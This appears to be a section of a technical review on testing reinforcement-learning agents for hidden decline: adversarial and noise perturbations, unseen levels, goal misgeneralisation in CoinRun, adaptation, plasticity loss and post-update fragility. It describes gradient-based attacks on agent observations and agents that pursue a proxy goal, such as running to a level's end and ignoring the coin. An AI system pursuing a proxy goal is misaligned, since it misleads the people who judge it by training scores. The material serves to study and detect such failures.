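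Berthelot and colleagues then tested how the methods handled a constant error in the expert's actions and random noise in the agent's observations. On the aircraft task, only Residual SAC kept a positive return. A Residual SAC agent always starts with the expert's action and adds a learned correction of limited size. Because of this limit, it did badly in ordinary conditions, where the expert needed large corrections. Berthelot and colleagues think the limit also explains its robustness, presumably because it keeps the agent's actions close to those of a controller that works tolerably well.

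This reversal happened on one of the four tasks. The disturbed agents had also trained for only 300,000 steps, compared with a million for the agents scored above, so dividing one set of scores by the other wouldn't measure retention. The study also compares training methods rather than checkpoints from one run. Still, on that task, anyone who used clean scores to choose an agent for windy conditions would have picked one that did much worse.

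### Robust Gymnasium

Researchers have mostly tested robustness with their own tasks and disturbances, which makes results hard to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 60 tasks, including ones with walking robots, robot arms and teams of agents, through a common interface. A tester can disturb the agent's observations, its actions, the reward it receives, or the environment.

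The disturbances come in four modes. The first is random noise, and the second is an adversary that picks the disturbance to do damage. The third and fourth change the environment, either by altering the robot itself, such as the length of its torso, or by altering its surroundings, such as the wind or the distance to a table. Gravity on a four-legged robot, for example, can vary from 9.81 to 19.82 metres per second squared, or roughly from normal to double. Any of these disturbances can act at every step, at intervals, or once per episode.

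Gu and colleagues distinguish two ways of using them. In an *in-training* test, the disturbance is present during both training and testing, so the agent has a chance to learn to handle it. In a *post-training* test, it appears only after training. To find out whether an ordinary run has lost robustness, one needs the post-training kind, applied to each checkpoint. An in-training test compares training methods instead. (Disturbing the reward only makes sense during training, since a frozen policy normally doesn't use the reward to choose its actions.)

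Their main test of standard algorithms used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with three random seeds. They added normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to either the observations or the actions. PPO's return fell quickly as the noise increased, and it fell further when the noise was added only after training. SAC's return also fell with noise.

The same noise strength can be large for one input and small for another. HalfCheetah's observations include joint angles in radians and speeds. An error of 0.1 in an angle is almost 6 degrees, which is a lot for a knee, while an error of 0.1 in a speed of several metres per second hardly matters. Scaling the noise to each input's normal variation would make the strengths easier to interpret.

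The frequency of a disturbance also affects how much reward an agent loses. Gu and colleagues disturbed the observations of a PPO agent on Ant, a four-legged robot, every 50 or every 100 steps at the same strength, and the agent lost more reward with the more frequent disturbance. When they disturbed actions every 50 steps, return fell steadily as they raised the strength from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.1. A description of a test should therefore include both the frequency and the strength of the disturbance.

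### Random noise and deliberate attacks

Random noise shows how a policy copes with typical errors. To find out how badly errors of the same size *could* hurt it, the tester needs an attacker. Let $\xi$ be a rule for choosing disturbances, $E^{\xi}$ the environment with that rule in force, and $\mathcal{B}_\eta$ the set of rules that never exceed strength $\eta$. With the policy frozen, the attacker solves

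$$\xi^*=\arg\min_{\xi\in\mathcal{B}_\eta} J(\pi,E^{\xi}).$$

Attacks do more damage than noise partly because an attacker can choose the direction of the perturbation. Suppose one direction in Walker2D's 17-dimensional observation space is especially harmful. Random noise of length $\eta$ will typically move the observation only about $\eta/\sqrt{17}$, or $0.24\eta$, along that direction, and half the time it will move it the harmless way. An attacker can move the observation by the full $\eta$ in the harmful direction at every step.

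One approach is to train a second agent whose reward is the first agent's loss. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Pinto, Davidson and colleagues used such an adversary to make training harder. For Walker2D, the adversary applied forces to both feet. They alternated between training the walker and training the adversary, keeping the other frozen each time. They reasoned that many differences between simulation and reality act like extra forces. Higher friction, for example, acts like a force on the foot against its direction of motion.

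Across 50 training runs on each of four robots, including Walker2D, adversarial training produced a higher average return than ordinary training, even without disturbances at test time. But when Glossop later tried the method on cart-pole, it gave no significant advantage against random forces on the pole, and ordinary PPO was the most robust to constant forces. Glossop's tests covered one simple task and always began from the same position, so they don't refute the original result, but they are a reason not to assume that adversarial training helps.

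Training an adversary for every checkpoint is expensive. A cheaper attack uses the agent's *critic*, the network that many algorithms train to estimate the value of each action. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Schott, Gherbi and colleagues compute the change in the observation that would lead the policy to the action with the lowest estimated value. If $x$ is the true observation, $\mu(x)$ the policy's average action and $q$ the critic's estimate, the attack replaces $x$ with

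$$x'=x-\eta\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert_2},\qquad g=\nabla_x\, q\big(\bar{x},\mu(x)\big),$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the same observation, held fixed. Only the action can vary, because the attacker wants to change what the agent does and not where the robot actually is. This takes a single step in the steepest direction, so it finds a harmful disturbance but not necessarily the worst one.

Attacks that use the agent's critic can mislead comparisons between checkpoints, because the critic usually keeps training along with the policy. If the critic becomes more accurate during a plateau, the attack may become more effective, and the policy will seem to lose robustness even though only the attack has improved. Two useful checks are running random noise at the same strengths and attacking all the checkpoints with the same set of critics.

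When comparing two checkpoints, a tester should tune a separate attack on each, with the same amount of search. If the tester tunes an attack on the later checkpoint and then tries it on the earlier one, the later checkpoint will almost certainly do worse, because the tester picked the attack to exploit that checkpoint's weaknesses.

### Searching for rare failures

Some failures occur without any disturbance, when the agent starts in an unlucky position. If an agent fails in 1 of 10,000 ordinary episodes, a test of 100 episodes will miss the problem 99% of the time. Even 3,000 episodes without a failure only rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,000 (with 95% confidence).

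Dangerous starting positions are hard to search for when the agent is good, because nearly every episode succeeds and there are few failures to guide the search. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues proposed learning from the failures of weaker agents. Earlier checkpoints of the same run fail often, and the training process has already recorded many of those failures. The tester uses them to train a classifier that predicts failure from the starting conditions, then tests the final agent mainly where the classifier predicts failure.

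Here is an invented example of how much this can save. Suppose the classifier marks 1% of starting conditions as risky, and 90% of the final agent's failures happen there. The failure rate within the risky 1% is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.0001}{0.01}=0.009,$$

so the tester will find a failure about every 111 episodes instead of every 10,000. To recover the overall failure rate, the tester weights each group by how often it normally occurs:

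$$0.01\times0.009+0.99\times0.00001\approx0.0001.$$

The tester can't skip the second term, because if the classifier is wrong, most of the failures may be among the conditions it marked as safe. Ruling that out still takes many ordinary episodes. This method therefore makes failures much easier to find, but it helps less with proving that they are rare.

A classifier trained on the failures of earlier checkpoints can predict only the kinds of failure those checkpoints had. If the agent has got worse in a completely new way, a search guided by the classifier may miss the conditions that cause it to fail. The search is more likely to detect a forgotten skill, because the earliest checkpoints hadn't learned that skill yet and may have failed in the same situations. Including those checkpoints in the training data and sampling some conditions at random should make the search more useful after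 reward has plateaued.

### How the tests can mislead

An agent that is robust to perturbations of one strength may not be robust to others, even weaker ones. Schott and colleagues further trained a SAC agent that had already learned HalfCheetah, this time under attacks on its observations. When every training attack had the same strength, the agent learned to withstand that strength but did much worse against considerably stronger or weaker attacks. Agents trained on randomly varied strengths were robust over a wider range. These experiments used three seeds, but they are a good reason to test the whole range of strengths and not only the one used in training.

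Robustness to one *kind* of change can transfer even less well. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents that had been through special training to resist tiny, carefully chosen changes to the pixels. She compared them with ordinary agents under more natural changes, such as brighter, blurred or slightly rotated images. Her measure of damage was

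$$I=\frac{\text{clean score}-\text{disturbed score}}{\text{clean score}-\text{minimum score}},$$

which is 0 for no loss and 1 for total collapse. Where the minimum score is zero, it is simply one minus retention. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to the brightness of every pixel, the specially trained agent collapsed almost completely, while the ordinary agent was barely affected.

Korkmaz concluded that ordinary agents are more robust than specially trained ones, but her results at fixed strengths are more mixed. In the game BankHeist, blurring the image lowered the ordinary agent's score by 98% by this measure, but lowered the score of one of the two specially trained agents by only 0.3%. Under most of the other changes, all the agents lost nearly everything, so those tests don't show which agent is more robust. Rotating the BankHeist screen by just 1.4 degrees was enough to ruin the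 ordinary agent's performance. The safer conclusion is that training against one kind of change can make an agent more fragile to another. Korkmaz attributes this to how the changes alter the image. The carefully chosen changes mostly add fine detail, while a change in brightness affects the whole image evenly.

During a reward plateau, an agent may become more robust to noise but less robust to changes in brightness. Tests that use only one kind of disturbance could therefore show an improvement and miss a decline that matters to the agent's users.

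A weak attack can also make an agent look more robust than it is. The agent's return under any attack is only an upper limit on its worst-case return, because a stronger attack could lower it further. Gu and colleagues compared two ways of disturbing a PPO agent's observations on Ant. One used random values between 0.2 and 0.8, and the other used a language model to choose the disturbance within the same range, given the current reward and observations. The language model's disturbances did more damage. Testing only the random values would therefore have overestimated the agent's robustness, and there's no reason to think the language model found the worst attack either.

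A perturbation test can also be too hard for any agent to pass. Pinto and colleagues noted that a strong enough adversary can always prevent the agent from doing its task. Schott and colleagues give the example of an agent crossing a narrow bridge. If the attacker blinds the agent just as it steps onto the bridge, no amount of training will get it across. Every checkpoint then scores equally badly, so the test can't detect a real loss of skill between two of them.

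Schott and colleagues therefore limit the attack by how much it leaves achievable. For a chosen fraction $\alpha$, the best possible policy must still be able to get at least

$$Q_{\text{worst}}+\alpha\,(Q_{\text{clean}}-Q_{\text{worst}}),$$

where $Q_{\text{clean}}$ and $Q_{\text{worst}}$ are the best achievable returns with no attack and under the worst allowed attack. If these are 4,000 and 1,000, then $\alpha=0.6$ means that a return of 2,800 must remain possible. The attack can be strong on open ground, where the agent has time to recover, but has to be weak on the bridge. In their HalfCheetah experiments, training with $\alpha=0.6$ gave higher returns under attack than training with either fixed or random strengths, and it also preserved more of the nominal return.

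Nobody knows the best possible policy for a complicated robot, so these values are estimated from a slightly older copy of the agent in training. That is reasonable for training, but a tester who relied on it could mistake the agent's weakness for an impossible task. A more independent check is to train a new agent under the disturbance and compare its score with the checkpoint's. If the new agent scores 3,000 and the checkpoint scores 500, the task is possible and the checkpoint is fragile. If the new agent fails too, the result is ambiguous, because learning under a very strong disturbance can fail even when a good policy exists.

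## How do unfamiliar tasks reveal lost generalisation or flexibility?

An agent that has memorised the routes through its training mazes may pass every perturbation test in those mazes and still get lost in a new one. Testers can detect this only by changing the task itself. The simplest change is to give the agent levels it hasn't practised. Testers can also rearrange the environment so that two goals that used to require the same behaviour now require different ones, or change what earns reward and measure how quickly the agent adjusts.

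### New levels of the same game

Video games and mazes suit this test because a program can generate as many levels as the tester wants, each from its own random seed. The tester splits the seeds into two groups, trains the agent only on levels from one group, and runs each frozen checkpoint on levels from both. The difference between the two scores is the generalisation gap.

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran this test throughout training. While several copies of their agent trained, one extra program kept loading the latest weights and playing the test levels, without sending anything back to the learner. This gave them a test curve to compare with the usual learning curve.

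Zhang and colleagues trained agents on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 grid mazes, in three versions of increasing difficulty. The agents had to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid objects with negative ones, and the best possible return was 2.1 in every maze. In every setting, the best agents reached this maximum on their training mazes. On new mazes, agents trained on more mazes scored higher, and those trained on only 10 did badly in all three versions.

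The test curves also show that, for a few agents with small training sets, further training worsened performance on new mazes, which is the pattern a hidden decline during a plateau would produce. For many others, especially those with large training sets, performance on new mazes stayed stable even after very long training. The plots cover only the five agents in each setting with the highest training reward late in the run, so we can't tell from them how common the decline was.

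To see how much an agent could memorise, Zhang and colleagues randomly reversed the rewards of objects in the training mazes and kept each maze's reversals the same every time it appeared. When they reversed half the rewards, an object's appearance gave no clue to its value, so an agent could do well only by remembering individual mazes. Agents trained on small sets of mazes still got close to the maximum return. An agent can therefore get a near-perfect training score without learning anything that helps in a new maze.

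They also tested whether random disturbances in the training mazes would expose this memorisation. Neither starting the agent in unusual places nor making it repeat its previous action at random reliably detected the problem, so perturbation tests on familiar levels cannot replace tests on new ones.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how many training levels an agent needs. They built a game called CoinRun, in which a character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right without hitting obstacles or monsters. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, with five random seeds for each number of levels. With the deeper of two networks, the agents solved these percentages of levels:

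| Training levels | Success on training levels (%) | Success on new levels (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 1,000 | 97.7 | 84.8 |
| 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The training scores are all within two points of each other, while the scores on new levels differ by more than 30 points. With the simpler network, the training score fell from 99.5% with 100 training levels to 89.2% with 16,000, even though success on new levels rose from 66.8% to 87.6%.

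In a further experiment with 500 training levels, Cobbe and colleagues made agents act more randomly during training, either by raising the bonus for policy entropy or by replacing some actions with random ones. Both changes improved success on new levels more than any of the standard methods against overfitting that they tried. Like the relay tests, this suggests that higher entropy can help, but it doesn't show what happens to a single agent as its entropy falls.

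More recent agents can have the same problem. *Retrieval-Augmented Decision Transformer* (2024) describes an agent that looks up past episodes in an external memory, so it can improve over repeated attempts at a maze without changing its weights. After training on 100 mazes, it earned an average reward of 0.65 on those mazes and 0.40 on 20 new ones. The paper attributes this gap to having too few training mazes. That is plausible, because Cobbe and colleagues found a gap of 24 percentage points in their own maze game with 1,000 training mazes, and no gap with 128,000.

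Twenty test mazes is also a small sample. Running an agent through the same 20 mazes many times gives a precise score for those mazes but leaves a lot of uncertainty about its score on others. If an agent always earned 1 in 40% of mazes and 0 in the rest, the standard error of its mean score across 20 mazes would be 0.11. As with the matched episodes of a perturbation test, the tester should give every checkpoint the same new levels, preferably several hundred.

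During a plateau, the return on training levels is flat, so if the gap between training and new levels widens by more than the margin, the agent must be doing worse on new levels. This usually means it has come to rely more on details of particular levels, but it could also have lost a general skill that new levels require more often. Disturbing the agent in its training levels may help distinguish these causes, because a lost skill should cause failures there too, while an agent following a memorised route may still succeed.

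### Two goals that coincide in training

Every ordinary CoinRun level, including those held back for testing, has its coin at the far right. An agent that runs right and ignores the coin therefore does as well on new levels as one that looks for the coin.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used PPO to train agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 CoinRun levels. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal.

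The training reward can't reveal the problem. Imagine a second reward that pays 10 points for reaching the end of the level. In training, the agent reaches the end exactly when it gets the coin, so the two rewards are equal at every step of every episode, whatever the agent does. It follows that

$$J_{\text{coin}}(\pi,E_0)=J_{\text{end}}(\pi,E_0)\quad\text{for every policy }\pi.$$

The learning algorithm gets information about the goal only through the rewards. If the researchers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end instead, the same random seed would have produced exactly the same agent. Even a million evaluation episodes under the training conditions wouldn't distinguish the two goals. The agent learns whichever goal is easier for its network and algorithm, and running right seems to be easier than finding a coin.

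Moving the coin separates the two goals, but the agent's score still has to be compared with a baseline, because the agent may bump into the coin on its way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, compared with 55.50% for a program that chose at random between three rightward moves. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the agent's small advantage comes from avoiding monsters and not getting stuck. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

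They also tested a proposed fix called ACE, a proprietary method from Armstrong's company. ACE compares pictures from the old and new levels, constructs two possible goals, and asks a person to choose between them. After further training on the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. This shows that the agent can do better than 59% with the coin in a random place, so the levels themselves aren't the obstacle. (As a test of the method, it would carry more weight if someone without a stake in it had run it.)

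An agent can score low in the moved-coin test because it dies or gets stuck, which is a loss of ability, or because it misses the coin and reaches the end, which is a wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues count these failures separately. They also propose a formal way to distinguish them, by calculating whether the agent's path is better explained by the pursuit of *some* goal or by an arbitrary rule for choosing actions. On artificial paths through a grid, the method gave a probability of goal pursuit above 0.999 for a path that led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 for one that wandered at random until it reached a familiar route. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for most agents the tester has to count outcomes instead.

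Finding out exactly what the agent is pursuing takes further tests. In ordinary levels, an agent that aims to run right and one that aims to reach the end wall behave the same way, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and kept running through it every time. Its critic, however, assigned the highest value to positions just in front of the wall. The policy and the critic had thus learned different substitutes for the coin, and inspecting the critic alone would have led to a wrong prediction of the agent's behaviour.

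Other games produced similar results. After training to reach a yellow line in a maze, an agent that had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem went for the gem 89% of the time. In a game where keys open chests and only chests earn reward, agents trained with too few keys kept collecting keys when there were far more than they needed. Collecting keys and earning reward didn't coincide perfectly during that training, but they went together often enough that the difference reduced reward very little.

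More varied training reduces the problem. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels, agents missed it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that scattering coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for an agent to find coins anywhere.

The 2% result also gives an idea of how little such a failure can affect the average. Suppose an agent gets the coin in every level, then begins to ignore it and gets it only by accident in levels where it has moved. With Armstrong and colleagues' crude program as a guide to accidental success, the average falls by

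$$0.02\times(1-0.555)=0.0089,$$

or 0.9 percentage points. That is easy to miss on a noisy learning curve, though the algorithm can still learn from it over many episodes. With no such levels in training, the cost is zero and nothing in the reward prevents the agent from drifting from one goal to the other.

These experiments were not designed to show that an agent lost the intended goal during a plateau, and the agents may have been heading for the right-hand end of the level since training began. To look for a change, a tester could run the moved-coin test on every checkpoint and record how often the agent dies, collects the coin and reaches the end. An agent that survives as often as before but collects fewer coins and reaches the end more often has shifted its goal, while one that only dies more often has lost skill.

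### A change in one place

Flexibility tests let the agent learn from the change, which the tests so far have not. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which checks whether an agent that learns of a change in one place can work out what it means elsewhere. Similarly, a person who finds a café has closed can choose a different one from home the next day, without first walking every old route again.

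The environment has two places where an episode can end, T1 and T2. The test then goes as follows (the rewards here are only examples):

1. **Original task.** T1 pays 4 points and T2 pays 2. The agent starts from all over the environment and trains until it reliably heads for T1.
2. **Local change.** The reward at T1 drops to 1. Nothing tells the agent that the task has changed, and every episode now starts in a small zone around T1 that the agent can't leave. It can discover the new reward, but it gets no new experience of the rest of the environment.
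3. **Full task again.** Episodes start everywhere once more. The best policy is now to head for T2 from almost everywhere outside the zone. The tester records how often the agent ends at the better of the two places as it continues to train.

If $f_k$ is the fraction of evaluation episodes that end at the better place at evaluation $k$ of the third phase, the *LoCA regret* is essentially the total shortfall

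$$\sum_k (1-f_k).$$

An agent that heads for T2 from the start of the third phase has a regret of zero, while one that needs 10 evaluations' worth of new experience before it switches completely has a regret of up to 10.

The test comes from neuroscience, where researchers use similar experiments to identify *model-based* behaviour in people and rodents. A model-based agent learns how its environment works and uses that to predict the results of its actions. It can therefore use what it learns about T1 to change its choices in places it hasn't visited recently. A model-free agent learns directly which actions have led to reward, so it usually has to retry the old routes to learn that they are no longer good.

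*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) argues that a smaller but nonzero regret doesn't show that an agent is closer to model-based behaviour, because better exploration or better internal features can also shorten retraining. In an environment with randomness, even an adaptive agent may not reach exactly zero regret.

*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) uses a simpler version with two phases. While the agent trains near T1, the tester runs separate evaluation episodes that start elsewhere, and the agent passes if its return is close to the best possible. Many agents train on a replay buffer, a store of past experience, which after the change still contains episodes in which T1 gave 4 points. These episodes contradict the new reward, but an agent that discards the whole buffer may forget how the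 rest of the environment works. The paper's method, local forgetting, discards old experience only in the area where new experience is coming in.

Old experience would also complicate a comparison between checkpoints. A later checkpoint's buffer may hold far more old episodes at T1, which alone could slow its adaptation. A fair test would give both checkpoints the same stored experience at the start of the local change. If the later checkpoint still does worse, it has become less able to apply what it learns from the local change elsewhere. However, a typical model-free agent may fail at every checkpoint, and then the test can't detect a decline because the agent never had this ability.

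### Training the agent again

A broader test of flexibility is to retrain a copy of each checkpoint on a new task, such as running backwards for an agent that learned to run forwards. The tester might give every copy the same number of steps and compare the average return over the whole retraining period. A newly initialised network trained on the same task provides a reference. If a late checkpoint learns more slowly than both an early one and the new network, further training has made the agent less flexible.

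A late checkpoint may adapt poorly to a new task for several reasons. It may start with behaviour that is especially unsuited to the task, such as running forwards very fast. Its policy entropy may be so low that it rarely tries anything else. Or its network may have lost plasticity. To isolate the effect of lost plasticity, one can train all the networks on the same recorded experience, so that their own behaviour doesn't affect the data they learn from.

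Dohare and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration of plasticity loss in *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2024). They trained networks on long sequences of tasks and found that the networks gradually became worse at learning new ones. They tracked three signs inside the networks:

- **Inactive neurons.** A neuron that outputs zero for every input contributes nothing, and with the most common type of neuron it also receives no learning signal, so it tends to stay inactive.
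- **Large weights.** When weights have grown large, an update of the usual size changes them by a smaller proportion, which can slow learning.
- **Low effective rank.** This measures how many independent patterns the neurons in a layer produce. If many neurons respond in nearly the same way, later layers have fewer distinct features to combine.

All three are easy to compute from a checkpoint and a fixed set of observations, but none directly measures how well the agent will learn a new task.

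In *Reward Inflation*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tracked inactive neurons over ordinary training runs of 3 million steps, using SAC agents on simulated robots. On HalfCheetah, the gradients (the signals used to update the network) weakened over the run, while the share of inactive neurons rose. One would expect weak gradients when an agent's predictions fit its experience well, so the process that makes the learning curve level off may also leave more of the network inactive.

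Lee and colleagues tested this link by slowly raising the rewards used in training, which strengthens the gradients. At 2% per 100,000 steps, rewards are about 1.8 times as large after 3 million steps. At 10%, they are about 17 times as large. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number doesn't change which policy is best, and they evaluated every agent with the original rewards. On HalfCheetah, the final share of inactive neurons was 40% without inflation, 38% at 2% and 33% at 10%. The pattern was similar on most of the other robots, but on Hopper, a one-legged robot, the share rose from 45% to 50% with 2% inflation.

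However, agents with fewer inactive neurons sometimes earned lower returns. The HalfCheetah agents with 10% inflation averaged a return of 14,186, compared with 15,241 without it. ReDo, a method that finds and resets inactive neurons, cut their share on Humanoid from 77% to 35%, but the average return fell from 5,826 to 5,494. A tester who stopped a run because inactive neurons had increased could easily discard a good agent.

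Lee and colleagues also trained HalfCheetah agents to run forwards for a million steps, then switched the reward to running backwards. Over the rest of training, agents with 2% inflation had a higher average return than those without it (eight runs each, p = 0.044). The advantage came mostly from faster recovery just after the switch, and later the two groups did about equally well. Inflation also gives recent experience more influence than old experience in the replay buffer, which should help after a switch even if plasticity is unchanged. Lee and colleagues therefore don't claim that inactive neurons explain the result.

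Connecting plasticity loss with a plateau would require switching copies of the same run to an unfamiliar task at several points, say after 1, 2 and 3 million steps, and checking whether the later copies recover more slowly. The copies might differ little if most of the loss happens early, as Bordne and Biedenkapp found in their noisy control tasks.

### Temporary forgetting

A retraining test can also measure how well the agent still performs the old task. If the agent practises only the new task, it will often lose the old skill almost entirely, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. Continuing to practise both tasks might prevent this.

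Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026), in *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, show that this isn't quite enough. They used cart-pole and a similar pendulum task, and made three versions of each by mixing the four observation numbers in different ways. The physics and rewards stayed the same, and the agent received a label identifying the version. Agents trained on one version, then on two, then on all three, with equal amounts of experience from each version introduced so far. Every algorithm could learn all three versions when trained on them together from the start.

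Even so, with each of the four algorithms, performance on an earlier version dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or completely. Pusch and colleagues call this a *stability gap*. The drop remained when they averaged over 50 seeds and repeated the experiment without clearing the replay buffers and the optimiser's internal state at each switch.

They then tested whether the loss was unavoidable. For the two versions of SAC, they took the weights from before and after a switch and built policies from weighted averages of the two. These in-between policies did about as well on the first version of the task as the two real checkpoints. So there was a route from the old weights to the new ones with little forgetting, but training had followed a worse one.

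Pusch and colleagues saw the drops because they tested every 15 steps for the first 30,000 steps after each switch. Tests run only at the end of each stage could have missed them. Conversely, if engineers add a new task or a new kind of disturbance during a plateau and happen to save a checkpoint during the drop, a temporary loss will look permanent. The tester should repeat the measurement later before calling the drop a decline.

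### Robust agents that learn slowly, and the reverse

Plasticity loss matters only if someone intends to train the agent further. A robot deployed with fixed weights never has to relearn anything, so slow relearning does it no harm. Inactive neurons needn't reduce its robustness either, because removing a neuron that outputs zero in every situation the robot meets wouldn't change its actions.

An agent can also be flexible but fragile. An untrained network usually learns quickly, but a robot it controls falls over at once. An early checkpoint may learn to walk backwards sooner than a late one and still fall after a small push. Resetting part of a network can restore its ability to learn but damage the behaviour it has already learned.

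Engineers who plan to retrain a robot for each new warehouse have good reason to prefer the early checkpoint, provided the robot can tolerate some falls while it learns. If they plan to freeze the weights and deploy the robot around people, they should choose the late checkpoint, even if it does poorly in the retraining test.

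## What can be read from the policy itself?

Every test so far requires someone to choose what to change, so it can miss failures under other changes. A tester can also examine a checkpoint in the ordinary training environment by slightly changing its weights, giving it one more training update, or looking at how it spreads probability over its actions. These methods don't measure robustness directly, so they work as warnings only if their results predict how the agent performs when conditions change. The evidence that they do ranges from fairly good to very thin.

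### One update away from a fall

*Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* (Rahn, D'Oro et al., 2023) examines how rough the *return landscape* is around the policies that training produces. In this landscape, a policy's weights are a position and its return is the height of the ground there. For a Walker2D policy with two layers of 256 neurons, the position has about 72,000 coordinates, one for each weight.

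The experiments isolate the effect of the weights by removing all other randomness. The robot always starts from the same position, the physics is deterministic, and the policy always takes the same action in the same state. Each set of weights $\theta$ therefore has a single return, $R(\theta)$.

They let the training algorithm supply the nudges. Each update uses a random batch of experience $X$, so one checkpoint has many possible successors. If $u(\theta,X)$ is the set of weights after one update, the *post-update return* is

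$$R\big(u(\theta,X)\big),$$

and its spread over random batches is the *post-update return distribution*. To estimate it, a tester copies the checkpoint, applies one update, runs the copy for one episode, records the return, throws the copy away and starts again from the same checkpoint. For algorithms that learn from a replay buffer, this requires the saved buffer and critic as well as the policy.

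Rahn and colleagues summarise the bad outcomes with the *left-tail probability*, the chance that an update leaves the agent with less than half of the most common return:

$$\text{LTP}=P\big[\,0\le Y<\tfrac12\,\text{mode}(Y)\,\big],$$

where $Y$ is the post-update return and the mode is its most common value. They estimate the mode by sorting the returns into 100 bins and taking the middle of the fullest one. The mean would be a worse reference point because failures drag it down, which would also lower the bar for counting as a failure.

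Here is an invented example with 1,000 alternative updates to each of two walkers. For the first walker, 940 updates give a return of about 4,000, and the other 60 make it fall early with about 1,000. The threshold is 2,000, so the left-tail probability is 60/1,000, or 6%. The mean is

$$0.94\times4000+0.06\times1000=3820.$$

The second walker scores about 3,820 after every update, so it has the same mean as the first but a left-tail probability of zero. The 95% interval around the first walker's 6% left-tail probability runs from about 4.5% to 7.5% with 1,000 updates, and would run from about 1% to 11% with only 100.

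As with retention, a robot that stands still can get a perfect score, which for left-tail probability is zero, so the return should always appear next to this probability.

### Equal returns, unequal neighbourhoods

Rahn and colleagues applied this to PPO, SAC and TD3, a relative of SAC whose policy outputs a single action instead of a probability distribution. They trained each algorithm with 20 seeds and saved 10 evenly spaced checkpoints per run, which gave 600 policies. They then tried 1,000 alternative updates on each policy. The TD3 and SAC runs lasted a million steps and the PPO runs 60 million.

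Policies with about the same mean return had very different spreads. Many did unexpectedly badly after some of the updates, in the worst cases after roughly 10% of them. For example, two SAC policies for Hopper earned similar returns, but one leaned into a curved gait that was sometimes faster and often failed after an update, while the other hopped upright, sometimes more slowly, and was very stable. This looks much like the way the marathon walkers gave up safety margin for speed.

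To find out how one small update could do so much damage, they took 10 failure-prone TD3 policies for each robot. For each policy, they paired a successful episode with a failing one, both from copies a single update away from the same checkpoint. In nearly every pair, the two copies collected reward at almost exactly the same rate until one suddenly misstepped. Walker2D then fell over, which ended the episode. HalfCheetah got stuck, but its episodes don't end early, so it sometimes recovered and carried on as before. The original policy was already so close to failure that a slight change in its actions was enough to make it fail, even though the update had not made the whole gait worse.

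If a slight change in the weights can do that, a push or a noisy sensor might too. Rahn and colleagues suggest that policies with a narrow spread may cope better with unexpected disturbances, but they didn't test this.

One of their side experiments is a reason for caution. They trained new networks to imitate TD3 policies. On Walker2D, the mean returns of the copies and originals correlated at 0.97, but their left-tail probabilities correlated at only 0.22. On HalfCheetah, both correlations were about 0.98. So on some robots, the spread seems to depend partly on how a network stores a behaviour. A perturbation test of a frozen policy measures only the behaviour itself. The copies and originals weren't tested in quite the same way, because the alternative updates for the copies were imitation updates.

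### Does the spread grow during training?

If the left-tail probability rose while return stayed flat, that would be a promising early sign of hidden decline. Rahn and colleagues don't plot left-tail probability against the age of the checkpoint, although their 600 policies include ten ages from every run. An appendix plots results against time, but this is the time when the agent collected the state from which a test episode starts. Those results are averaged over all checkpoints and show no clear pattern.

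The closest thing to a comparison over time is a list of 12 pairs of TD3 checkpoints. Each pair comes from a single run and has similar returns but different spreads. The list doesn't mark which checkpoint in a pair was less stable. If the less stable one comes first, as it does in the text's description of the method, it was the later checkpoint in all nine pairs from Ant, Hopper and Walker2D, and the earlier one in all three from HalfCheetah. Rahn and colleagues picked the pairs to illustrate a contrast, so we can't infer from the list how common either order is.

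They used such pairs in another experiment, which may help explain why a decline could stay hidden. They blended the weights of two checkpoints in varying proportions and measured the return of each blend. Return collapsed for many blends of checkpoints from different runs, but barely dropped on average when the checkpoints came from the same run, even if they were hundreds of thousands of updates apart. A stable policy and a fragile one from the same run can therefore be connected by a straight line in weight space along which return stays nearly constant. Training doesn't follow that straight line, but it could plausibly drift from one policy to the other without a dip in the learning curve.

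### Making the neighbourhood quieter

Rahn and colleagues also tried to make fragile policies more robust. Before accepting a TD3 update, they estimated the post-update returns around both the old and the new weights, and compared the averages of the lowest tenth of returns. If the new average was too low, they undid the update. After 40 updates, this procedure had reduced the left-tail probability more than ordinary TD3 had.

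The drawback is that measuring one checkpoint with 1,000 updates takes 1,000 episodes of up to 1,000 steps each. That can add up to a million simulated steps, as many as the entire TD3 training run.

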